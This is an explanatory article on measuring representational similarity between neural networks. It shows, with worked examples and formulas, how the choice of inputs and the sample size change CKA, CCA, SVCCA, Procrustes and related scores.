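# How the choice of reference distribution changes verdicts about whether two models represent the same thing

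## What does it mean for two models to represent the same thing?

Representational similarity is how alike two neural networks are internally, as distinct from whether they give the same answers. Neuroscientists use it to compare artificial networks with recordings from the visual cortex. In AI safety, it matters when, for example, someone has built a deception detector on one model's internals and wants to know whether it will work on another model. Researchers usually measure it by feeding both networks the same inputs, recording what happens inside each, and reducing the two records to a single score. The score depends on the inputs as well as the networks, and changing the inputs can sometimes change it enough to reverse the conclusion.

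A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers that the previous layer produced. When the network processes a sentence, all the activations at a given layer form a vector, which is the network's representation of that sentence at that layer.

"Representation" means less here than in ordinary speech. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the word's meanings across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. In the loosest sense, common in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about the input represents it. A stricter sense requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later stages could use, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it. Similarity scores don't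 exactly match any of these senses. Two layers can carry the same information and still get a low score, because most scores compare how the information is laid out. Layout can determine whether information is easy to use. For example, the signal leaving the retina contains the information needed to identify an object, but a simple linear readout couldn't recover it. A high score also doesn't show whether either network uses the information it encodes.

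### Why neurons cannot be matched one to one

The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so comparing neuron 17 in one network with neuron 17 in another doesn't show whether the networks represent the same thing. If we swap two neurons in a hidden layer along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network still computes exactly the same function. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ such orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten neurons, and the counts multiply across hidden layers (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026). Two networks may also have layers of different widths, in which case no complete pairing of their neurons exists.

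Even when two networks are trained on the same data, few neurons in one may have a close counterpart anywhere in the other. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five language models that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the others. They counted a neuron as having a counterpart if its best correlation with a neuron in each other model, averaged across those models, was at least 0.5 above a baseline from randomly rotated layers. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in the medium-sized model met this threshold, as did about 4% in the small model.

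The idea works no better for larger models, because a smaller share of their neurons match. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted pairs of neurons that are each other's best match across independently trained models, going up to 30 billion parameters for language and 5 billion for vision. The number of matches grows as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons bring only about four times as many matches. They attribute this to the remaining neurons each mixing several features, in combinations peculiar to one model. In both studies, two neurons match if their activations rise and fall together on a particular collection of text or images, so another collection could yield other pairs.

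Researchers mostly compare groups of neurons or whole layers. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) justifies this by arguing that the next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs and adding constants, so two groups of neurons have essentially learned the same representation if their activations differ only by an operation of that kind.

### Comparing responses to shared inputs

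Two networks do have their inputs in common. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes a model's representation of a set of inputs as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. A similarity measure takes two such matrices, with the same inputs in the same order, and returns one number. Here are invented activations for two models, A and B, with two neurons each.

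| Input | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was wonderful | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The film was dreadful | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The meal was wonderful | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The meal was dreadful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B is A with its neurons in the other order. The first neuron of A is high for praise and the first neuron of B is high for films, so we find no correlation if we compare these two neurons. We don't want a score to count this change of order as a difference.

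A similarity measure is invariant to a change in a representation if the change leaves the score the same. Most measures are invariant to reordering the neurons, and many are also invariant to rotation. If we plot A's four rows as points in a plane and rotate the plane, the coordinates change but the distances between inputs do not. For example, the first and last sentences are $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ apart before and after the rotation, and they are the same distance apart in B.

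Researchers disagree about how much further to go, as Klabunde and colleagues recount. Raghu and colleagues, who proposed the measure SVCCA, argued that a score should also stay the same under any invertible linear transformation, even one that stretches one direction a hundredfold, because a linear layer added afterward could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed the measure CKA, replied that such stretching affects how a network trains. They added that when a layer has more neurons than the comparison has inputs, this standard makes all full-rank representations equivalent.

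All of these invariances concern the columns of the table. The rows matter too, and one way to see how is through the covariance matrix, written $\Sigma$. The variance of a neuron is the average squared deviation of its activation from its own mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations, and it is positive when the two tend to rise together. $\Sigma$ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it. For model A over the four sentences,

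$$\Sigma_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros arise because praise and subject vary independently in this set. Keeping only some of the sentences can change these statistics, even though model A stays the same. If we keep only the first and last sentences, both variances are unchanged, but the covariance rises from 0 to 2, the highest value these variances permit, and the two neurons look redundant. If we keep only the film sentences instead, the variance of neuron 2 falls to zero, and the data give no evidence that A distinguishes films from meals.

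### The reference distribution

The reference distribution is the distribution of inputs over which we compare two models. It determines which inputs can occur and how often. For example, text that is one-tenth code and text that is half code are different reference distributions, even if the code and the other text come from the same sources.

Some definitions of similarity depend explicitly on a distribution of inputs, $P$. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, define a distance whose square is an average over pairs of inputs drawn from $P$. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) expresses a different family of distances through covariance matrices, with every average taken over $P$, and notes that a different choice of $P$ gives a different notion of distance. Under these definitions, a claim about how similar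 two models are is incomplete unless it specifies $P$.

Nobody can run every possible photograph or sentence through a model, so the comparison uses a finite sample. If the sample is too small, the score is noisy, and adding inputs from the same source reduces the noise. But if that source doesn't represent the inputs we want to compare the models on, adding more of them won't correct the resulting error. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) states that a test set lets us approximate the true distance between two networks if its statistics match those of the real world. It is hard to know whether this condition holds for a model whose future users and uses nobody can list in advance.

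### Levels, orderings and trends

A score of 0.8 is not yet a conclusion. The verdicts that people draw from scores come in three kinds, and a change of inputs can overturn one while sparing another:

- A level: A and B are alike, or they are not.
- An ordering: A is closer to B than to C.
- A trend: as models get larger, they become more alike.

Suppose models A and B have a similarity score of 0.9 on news text and 0.5 on code, while A and C score 0.7 on news and 0.3 on code. The code score undermines a claim, based on news text alone, that A and B are alike, but A is closer to B than to C on both datasets. The ranking can also change while the scores barely move. If A and B score 0.81 on news and 0.80 on code, while A and C score 0.80 on news and 0.81 on code, then A is closer to B on news and closer to C on code. A trend across model sizes can disappear even when the score for the large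 models stays the same. If pairs of small, medium and large models score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on one dataset but all score 0.8 on another, similarity grows with size only on the first.

The effect of changing the inputs depends on whether all the scores move together. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) distinguish a shift common to all the systems under comparison, which changes values but not rankings, from a shift that differs between systems, which can change rankings. In their study of how speech models represent vowels, rankings were more stable than values. I would not trust rankings in general on this basis, since even a small uneven shift can reverse a close one.

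### Choices made before any formula

Khaous and Wisniewski also point out that an invariance describes how a measure behaves on a given matrix. Researchers must first decide what the rows of that matrix are, and no invariance can correct that decision. It involves at least four choices: which inputs to include, how to group them, which layer to read and, for language models, which token position to use.

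The choice of which inputs to include can matter more than it seems. For their vision models, Dravid and colleagues used 50,000 images that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had produced from the category labels of the ImageNet dataset. This is reasonable when one of the two models being compared is itself a generator, but it means the reference distribution consists of synthetic pictures of ImageNet's categories rather than photographs people have taken.

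Grouping matters whenever a row stands for several inputs, as when researchers average over all the examples of a category. If we average the table above by subject, model A has the rows (2, 4) for films and (2, 0) for meals, which no longer show the difference between praise and complaint. If we average the same activations by tone, we get (3, 2) and (1, 2), which no longer show the difference between films and meals.

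The choice of layer can favour one model over another. A network with 40 layers has 40 representations, so reporting each model at its best-scoring layer gives the deeper model more chances at a high score. Khaous and Wisniewski treat comparison at the same relative depth (halfway through each network, say) as one partial control for this.

Token position is the least familiar of the four, and its effect can be large. A language model has a separate set of activations at each token, so researchers must pick one token or average over several. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, each with a request to imagine the scene. They compared Qwen's final layer with a vision model given the corresponding images, using CKA, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same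 items relative to one another. With the same captions, images and models, the score rose from 0.184 when they averaged activations over the prompt tokens to 0.410 when they averaged over the tokens Qwen generated in reply. However, at a generated token Qwen is processing its own earlier text along with the caption, so part of the input comes from one of the models being compared.

### Representations and outputs

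We could also compare only the networks' outputs, which Klabunde and colleagues call functional similarity. This avoids the matching problem, because in two image classifiers with the same categories, the output for "cat" means cat in both. The result still depends on the choice of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree closely because the test inputs were easy, and may disagree on unusual ones.

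If two classifiers give different outputs for the same input, their representations of it must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Identical outputs are much weaker evidence that the representations match. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks and found weights for which the hidden activations, when plotted, trace the shape of an elephant, while the network still fits its training data as well as possible. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, found that some small nonlinear networks that compute exactly the same function arrange their inputs in nearly uncorrelated ways, while some that compute different functions arrange them very similarly.

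Suppose models A and B from the table also receive short computer programs. A responds with (3, 0) to programs that run and (1, 0) to programs that crash, while B responds with (2, 2) to all of them. The two models represent the same thing on reviews, up to the order of their neurons, but not on code, where only A's responses distinguish programs that run from programs that crash.

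## How do the inputs enter CKA, SVCCA and related scores?

These scores depend on the data used to compute them. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, defined a neuron's representation as its responses to a finite set of inputs from a training or validation set. They considered using its outputs on every possible input, but this is infeasible, and they mainly wanted to know how networks represent a specific dataset, such as natural images. Later papers often omit the dataset from the notation, but Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, write $\mathrm{CKA}(f, g; S_m)$ for the score of layers $f$ and $g$ on a set $S_m$ of $m$ examples.

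To see what the inputs do, it helps to replace the finite sample with the reference distribution $P$ itself, as Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, do for several measures. Let $A(x)$ be model A's activations on input $x$, minus their mean over $P$, and let $B(x)$ be the same for model B. Then define

$$\Sigma_A = \mathbb{E}[A(x)A(x)^\top], \qquad \Sigma_B = \mathbb{E}[B(x)B(x)^\top], \qquad \Sigma_{AB} = \mathbb{E}[A(x)B(x)^\top],$$

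where every average is over $P$. The first two are covariance matrices. The third, the cross-covariance matrix, has one entry for each pairing of a neuron in A with a neuron in B.

Linear CKA, CCA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance depend on these three matrices and nothing else. Two datasets that produce the same three matrices therefore give the same scores, even if they have no text or images in common. (A finite sample gives only estimates of the matrices, which can bias the score.)

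### Three models that share one feature per pair

Suppose texts have three properties that vary independently: how positive a text is ($a$), how formal it is ($b$) and how long it is ($c$). Take three new models with two neurons each:

- Model A has neurons $(a, b)$.
- Model B has neurons $(a, c)$.
- Model C has neurons $(b, c)$.

Each pair of models shares exactly one property. The variances of $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on which texts we use. In product reviews, positivity might vary a lot and formality only a little, while in a mixture of contracts and chat messages it might be the other way round. Below, we change only the texts.

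### Linear CKA

CKA compares how two models arrange pairs of inputs. Draw two inputs $x$ and $x'$ independently from $P$ and take the dot product $A(x)\cdot A(x')$, which is large when the two inputs push A's activations away from their mean in the same direction. Do the same for B. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two models' dot products, taken over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(A(x)\cdot A(x'))\,(B(x)\cdot B(x'))\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(A(x)\cdot A(x'))^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(B(x)\cdot B(x'))^2\big]}}.$$

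We can simplify the numerator by writing each dot product as a sum over neurons. Since $x$ and $x'$ are independent, the expectation of each term splits into two equal factors:

$$\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)B_j(x)]\;\mathbb{E}[A_i(x')B_j(x')] = \sum_{i,j}(\Sigma_{AB})_{ij}^2 = \lVert\Sigma_{AB}\rVert_F^2.$$

The last expression is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The same step in the denominator gives

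$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert\Sigma_{AB}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Sigma_A\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_B\rVert_F}.$$

Now let $a$, $b$ and $c$ have variances 10, 1 and 1. The only nonzero entry of $\Sigma_{AB}$ is the variance of the shared feature $a$, so the numerator is $10^2 = 100$. The covariance matrices of A and B both have 10 and 1 on the diagonal, so each has norm $\sqrt{101}$, and CKA(A, B) is $100/101 \approx 0.99$. Models A and C share only $b$, so their score is $1/(\sqrt{101}\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.07$. If we switch to texts where the variances are 1, 10 and 1, CKA(A, B) becomes 0.07 and CKA(A, C) becomes 0.99. We would conclude from the first dataset that A is nearly identical to B and almost unrelated to C, and from the second that the reverse is true.

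Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought CKA to neural networks, give a version of the formula that shows where this comes from. It uses each model's principal components, which are uncorrelated directions in activation space, ordered by variance. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of A's $i$-th component, $\mu_j$ the variance of B's $j$-th, and $r_{ij}$ the correlation between the two over $P$. Then

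$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Each squared correlation is weighted by the product of two variances, one from each model. If a shared feature has ten times the variance of another in both models, it gets a hundred times the weight.

A direction can have high variance because the data vary a lot along it or because the model amplifies it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that rescaling or duplicating a feature inside a network changes that feature's weight in linear CKA. In our example, if all three variances are 1, every pair of models scores 0.5. If model A has ten copies of its $b$ neuron instead of one, CKA(A, B) falls to 0.07 and CKA(A, C) rises to 0.70. A score of 0.07 between A and B could therefore mean that most of A's neurons encode formality, or only that the texts vary much more in formality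 than in positivity.

The mean also depends on the reference distribution, and CKA subtracts it. The original kernel alignment, which Cristianini and colleagues introduced in 2001, did not subtract the mean. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) added this step and used an example to show why it matters. Each input is $-1$ or $+1$ and its label has the same sign, so the inputs match the labels perfectly. The similarity between two inputs is their dot product plus 1. The uncentered score is 0.71 when the two classes are equally common and approaches 1 as the share of either class approaches 100%. The centered score is 1 for any mix of the two classes. Centering removes one way in which the composition of a dataset affects the score, but it doesn't remove the weighting by variance.

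Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is the same quantity as two older statistics, the RV coefficient of 1976 and Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951.

### CCA

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, removes the variances. It goes back to Hotelling in 1936, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) recounts. CCA looks for a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible over $P$:

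$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,v}\;\frac{w^\top\Sigma_{AB}\,v}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_A w}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_B v}}.$$

CCA then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own model, and continues until the smaller model has no directions left. The similarity score is the mean of the correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \ldots$ or the mean of their squares.

Whitening each model's activations first gives the same correlations. Whitening multiplies the activations by $\Sigma_A^{-1/2}$, which rescales activation space so that every direction has variance 1 and orthogonal directions are uncorrelated. The canonical correlations are the singular values of $\Sigma_A^{-1/2}\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_B^{-1/2}$. For two models of equal width, the mean squared correlation equals the linear CKA of the whitened activations. In terms of principal components, CCA sums the same $r_{ij}^2$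 as CKA but weights them equally.

For models A and B, the first canonical correlation is 1 because both contain $a$, and the second is 0 because $b$ and $c$ are independent, so mean CCA is 0.5. Models A and C also score 0.5, and neither score changes if the variance of $a$ increases from 1 to 10 or to a million.

CCA still depends on the reference distribution, because it depends on how properties correlate in the data. Suppose formality and length have correlation $r$ instead of 0. The canonical correlations of A and B are then 1 and $|r|$, so mean CCA is $(1+|r|)/2$, which is 0.9 when $r = 0.8$. If length increases in exact proportion to formality, $r = 1$ and CCA(A, B) is 1, even though model A still has no neuron for length and model B has none for formality. The models count as equivalent under CCA because a linear readout can recover either property from the other on these texts. CKA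 also rises, though not always as far. With variances 1, 10 and 1, it rises from 0.07 at $r = 0$ to 0.77 at $r = 1$, and stays below 1 because $b$ still has ten times the variance of $c$.

CCA also depends on whether a property varies at all, which is determined by the distribution's support (the set of inputs that can occur). If every text is equally formal, $b$ has zero variance and $\Sigma_A$ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to drop the constant direction, which leaves only $a$ in A. CCA(A, B) is then 1 and CCA(A, C) is 0. If $b$ has any nonzero variance, however small, both scores return to 0.5.

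### SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues wanted a comparison of layers that, like CCA, ignored invertible linear changes, but they thought many low-variance directions in a network were mostly noise. In their example, one layer has 50 directions and two others have 200 each, 50 of which match the first layer perfectly. The remaining 150 directions are noise in one of the larger layers and useful in the other, but CCA gives the same correlations between the small layer and either large one.

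SVCCA has two steps. It first keeps the highest-variance principal components of each layer, as many as are needed to account for 99% of the variance. It then applies CCA to those components and averages the correlations. Variance affects the score only by determining which directions the first step keeps.

With variances 10, 1 and 1 for $a$, $b$ and $c$, feature $a$ makes up $10/11$, or 91%, of the variance in each model. This is below the 99% threshold, so SVCCA keeps both directions and the score is 0.5, as for CCA. With variances 1000, 1 and 1, $a$ makes up 99.9% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps only $a$ in both models and the score is 1. With variances 1, 1000 and 1, SVCCA keeps only $b$ in model A but keeps both $a$ and $c$ in model B, where they vary equally. The score is 0 because $b$ is uncorrelated with $a$ and $c$.

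If the variance of $a$ grows from 1 while the others stay at 1, SVCCA(A, B) remains at 0.5 until the variance of $a$ reaches 99, then jumps to 1. A small change in the mix of texts can therefore leave the score unchanged or change it greatly, depending on how close a direction is to the cut-off.

These numbers depend on two choices that differ between published descriptions of SVCCA. The first is how to apply the 99% rule. The main text of Raghu and colleagues' paper applies it to variance, while the formula in their appendix applies it to singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. Under the appendix formula, the jump comes at a variance ratio of 9,801 to 1, so a ratio of 1000 to 1 would leave the score at 0.5. The second choice is what to divide by. I have averaged over the directions that SVCCA keeps, as Kornblith and colleagues do. Raghu and colleagues describe dividing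 by the size of the smaller layer, which would turn the score of 1 into 0.5 and leave the 0 unchanged. Both choices are worth checking when comparing SVCCA scores across papers.

Ridge CCA reduces the influence of low-variance directions more gradually. It adds a constant $\kappa$ to each variance before dividing by it, so a direction with variance $\lambda$ gets weight $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$ instead of being kept or dropped entirely. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalization, the score moves from CCA at $\kappa = 0$ toward linear CKA as $\kappa$ grows. With variances 10, 1 and 1 and $\kappa = 1$, A and B score 0.77, while A and C score 0.34. GULP, the measure proposed by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, uses the same kind of adjustment. The researcher has to choose $\kappa$, and its effect depends on its size relative to the variances, so the same $\kappa$ can be large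 for one dataset and small for another.

### Procrustes distance and RSA

Procrustes distance treats each model's activations as a cloud of points and rotates or reflects one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible. The squared distance is the average squared gap that remains. In the population form that *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* uses, it equals

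$$\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A(x) - Q\,B(x)\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B - 2\lVert\Sigma_{AB}\rVert_*,$$

where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections, $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Dividing $\lVert\Sigma_{AB}\rVert_*$ by $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B}$ gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The method is a classical one. Smith and colleagues used it in 2017 to align word embeddings from different languages, before it became common for comparing network layers.

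The formula resembles that of CKA, but it adds up singular values where CKA adds up their squares. Variance therefore matters less. A shared feature with ten times the variance of another counts ten times as much here and a hundred times as much in CKA. This is how models A and B score as the texts change:

| Variances of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | SVCCA (99% of variance) | Procrustes similarity |
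|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1, 10, 1 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1000, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1000, 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

To get the scores of A and C, swap the variances of $a$ and $b$.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008 for comparing sets of brain measurements. For each model, it computes how similar the responses to every pair of inputs are, then correlates the two models' lists of similarities. Klabunde and colleagues explain that RSA is a framework because researchers can choose one measure for comparing responses and another for comparing the lists. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation for the responses and Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, for the lists.

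Some versions of RSA are very close to CKA. With squared distances between inputs, Pearson correlation between the lists, and normally distributed $a$, $b$ and $c$, RSA gives the same 0.99 and 0.07 in the three-model example. With Spearman correlation, the score depends on the whole shape of the distribution, not only on the covariance matrices. This needn't matter much in practice. In a study of people looking at scenes, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), switching from Pearson to Spearman correlation barely changed which brain regions matched best. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.99. Switching to CKA gave a correlation of 0.91. One high-level visual region scored higher under CKA and the early visual areas scored lower, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

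### Mutual nearest neighbors

Nearest-neighbor scores depend only on which inputs are closest to each other. For each input, models A and B each give a list of its $k$ nearest neighbors among the other inputs. Klabunde and colleagues define the score for that input as the number of neighbors the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct inputs across both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbor score divides by $k$ instead. If the lists share 5 of 10 neighbors, the first version gives $5/15 \approx 0.33$ and the second gives 0.5. Both versions then average over all inputs.

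The inputs also affect nearest-neighbor scores because they are the candidate neighbors. Suppose positivity varies far more than formality or length. In a small sample, the nearest texts to a given text are mostly those with similar positivity, so models A and B largely agree on the neighbors. If we draw many more texts from the same distribution and keep $k$ at 10, the ten nearest texts get closer, until many candidates match on positivity and the neighbors depend on formality in A and length in B. The overlap then falls toward zero, although neither the models nor the distribution has changed. A nearest-neighbor score should therefore be reported with both $k$ and the number of inputs.

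### Which directions should count?

These measures differ mainly in how much low-variance directions count toward the score. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) relates these scores to linear readouts trained on each model to predict a random target number for every input. The agreement between the two readouts' predictions, averaged over many random sets of targets and normalized, is linear CKA if the training penalizes large weights, and mean squared CCA if it penalizes the variance of the readout's output instead. A readout needs large weights to amplify a feature that barely varies, so that feature counts little toward CKA. If a later layer of the network can easily supply large weights, CKA counts the feature too little.

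Kornblith and colleagues defended weighting by variance with a test. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then checked whether each layer was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA and 11.1% for the best version of CCA. The advantage was much less clear for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. On translation models, CCA identified the right sublayer 95.2% of the time using activations taken after the residual connection, compared with 73.6% for linear CKA. The classifier result is good evidence for similar networks and images, but I wouldn't conclude from it that comparisons should always favor high-variance directions.

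Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures miss differences that matter. They deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they compared the result with the original representation and counted the difference as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models with different random starting weights. They also trained a probe to classify sentence sentiment from the remaining components. With CKA, the difference became detectable only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). With Procrustes distance, it became detectable after about 85% had been deleted, when accuracy was 70%. With a version of CCA that gives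 more weight to directions accounting for more of a model's activations, it became detectable after about 55% had been deleted, when accuracy was 75%.

That version of CCA, however, rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting weights as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model. A measure that picks up low-variance directions also picks up differences between training runs that may not matter. Procrustes distance did reasonably well on both tests, so it is a sensible default when we don't know in advance which directions are important.

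None of these weightings distinguishes a direction that has low variance because it is unimportant from one that has low variance because the inputs that activate it are rare. Suppose one neuron has activation 1 on requests for help with a crime and 0 on everything else, and such requests make up one in 10,000 inputs. Its variance is about 0.0001. A neuron that has activation 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest has variance 0.25, which is 2,500 times as large. If two models share both neurons, CKA gives the common one about six million times as much weight. SVCCA with a 99% cut-off would discard the rare neuron if these were the only two. CCA would weight them equally, but in a sample of 10,000 inputs its estimate for the rare neuron would rest on about one request. If we raise the share of such requests in the reference distribution to one in 100, the rare neuron's weight in the numerator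 of CKA grows by a factor of nearly 10,000.

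## Is a changed score a real difference or a result of too few inputs?

Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.8 on 200 news articles and 0.6 on 200 computer programs. The models may represent news more similarly than code, or the gap may come from which articles were sampled, in which case another 200 articles might also have given 0.6.

A small sample adds noise to a score and can also bias it. Noise varies from one draw of inputs to the next, so we can see it by drawing again. Bias pushes the score in the same direction on every draw of that size, so repeated draws can give similar scores that are all too high or all too low. Bias is a particular danger when a layer has more neurons than the comparison has inputs. This is common with language models, where researchers often run a few hundred prompts through layers of several thousand neurons.

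### When every wide layer gets the same score

With too few inputs, CCA cannot distinguish between models. Kornblith and colleagues proved this for any measure $s$ that, like CCA, is invariant to invertible linear transformations. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activations of two models with $p$ neurons each on the same $n$ inputs. Suppose both matrices have rank $n$, which requires $p \geq n$ and means that no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Then $s(X,Z) = s(Y,Z)$ for every third representation $Z$.

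To prove this, we add $p-n$ rows to $X$, orthogonal to the existing ones and independent of each other, to get an invertible square matrix $X'$. We do the same to $Y$ to get $Y'$. The matrix $M = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible, and $X'M = Y'$. The first $n$ rows of this equation are $XM = Y$, so an invertible transformation turns one model's activations into the other's, and $s$ does not distinguish them.

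For example, if a two-neuron model responds to two inputs with (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activation matrix is the identity, and multiplying it by any invertible matrix $M$ gives $M$. Under the measure, this model is therefore equivalent to every two-neuron model whose two responses are not multiples of each other.

If we set $Z = X$, then $Y$ gets the same score against $X$ as $X$ gets against itself. For CCA, every canonical correlation is then 1, and this already happens at $p = n-1$ because subtracting the means uses up one dimension. We therefore learn nothing about the models from a perfect CCA score on 200 prompts and 4,096 neurons. SVCCA avoids the problem only if its first step leaves far fewer directions than there are inputs. Collecting more inputs isn't always realistic. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than their training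 sets have examples.

The theorem does not apply to CKA and Procrustes distance because they are invariant to rotations but not to stretching. The distances between inputs can still differ between two models when neurons outnumber inputs.

### Why plain CKA comes out too high

CKA has a different problem. It is defined using two inputs drawn independently from the reference distribution, but the usual calculation on a sample of $n$ inputs averages over all $n^2$ ordered pairs, including the $n$ pairs that match an input with itself. The dot product of an activation vector with itself is always positive, and large in a wide layer. Both models therefore have large values for the same $n$ pairs, even if they have nothing else in common.

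To see how much this matters, take two unrelated layers of $d$ neurons whose activations are all independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The dot product of an input with itself is about $d$, while for two different inputs it averages zero and has a typical size of $\sqrt{d}$. In the numerator of CKA, the self-pairs contribute about $nd^2$ and the other pairs roughly cancel. In the denominator, the other pairs don't cancel, because each dot product is squared, and they add about $n^2d$. The score is then approximately

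$$\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{d+n}.$$

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a slightly more exact formula from earlier statistical work. For layers of equal width, the formula is $d/(d+n+1)$. With $d = 8{,}192$ neurons and $n = 200$ inputs, it gives a score of 0.976 for pure noise. We would need about 74,000 inputs to lower that score to 0.1.

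The bias also depends on width, so it can change how scores are ordered. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. By their formula, the score rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, although none of the matrices are related. They found a similar problem when comparing image classifiers with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of people looking at pictures. Plain CKA increased from layer to layer, but it increased in the same way after they shuffled the recordings so that brain responses no longer matched the pictures shown to the classifier. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that later layers are more like the brain.

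Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) measures the effective number of directions by the participation ratio, $\gamma = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components. This ratio equals $d$ when all $d$ variances are equal and is small when a few dominate. With unequal variances, the calculation above gives about $\gamma/(\gamma+n)$, so two unrelated layers with 8,192 neurons but a participation ratio of 20 would score only about 0.09 on 200 inputs.

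### What debiasing corrects

The remedy is to leave out the self-pairs. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two models' $n \times n$ tables of dot products with the diagonals set to zero. Let $k_i$ and $l_i$ be the sums of their $i$-th rows, and let $k$ and $l$ be the sums of all their entries. Song and colleagues' unbiased estimate of the numerator of CKA is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i+\frac{k\,l}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

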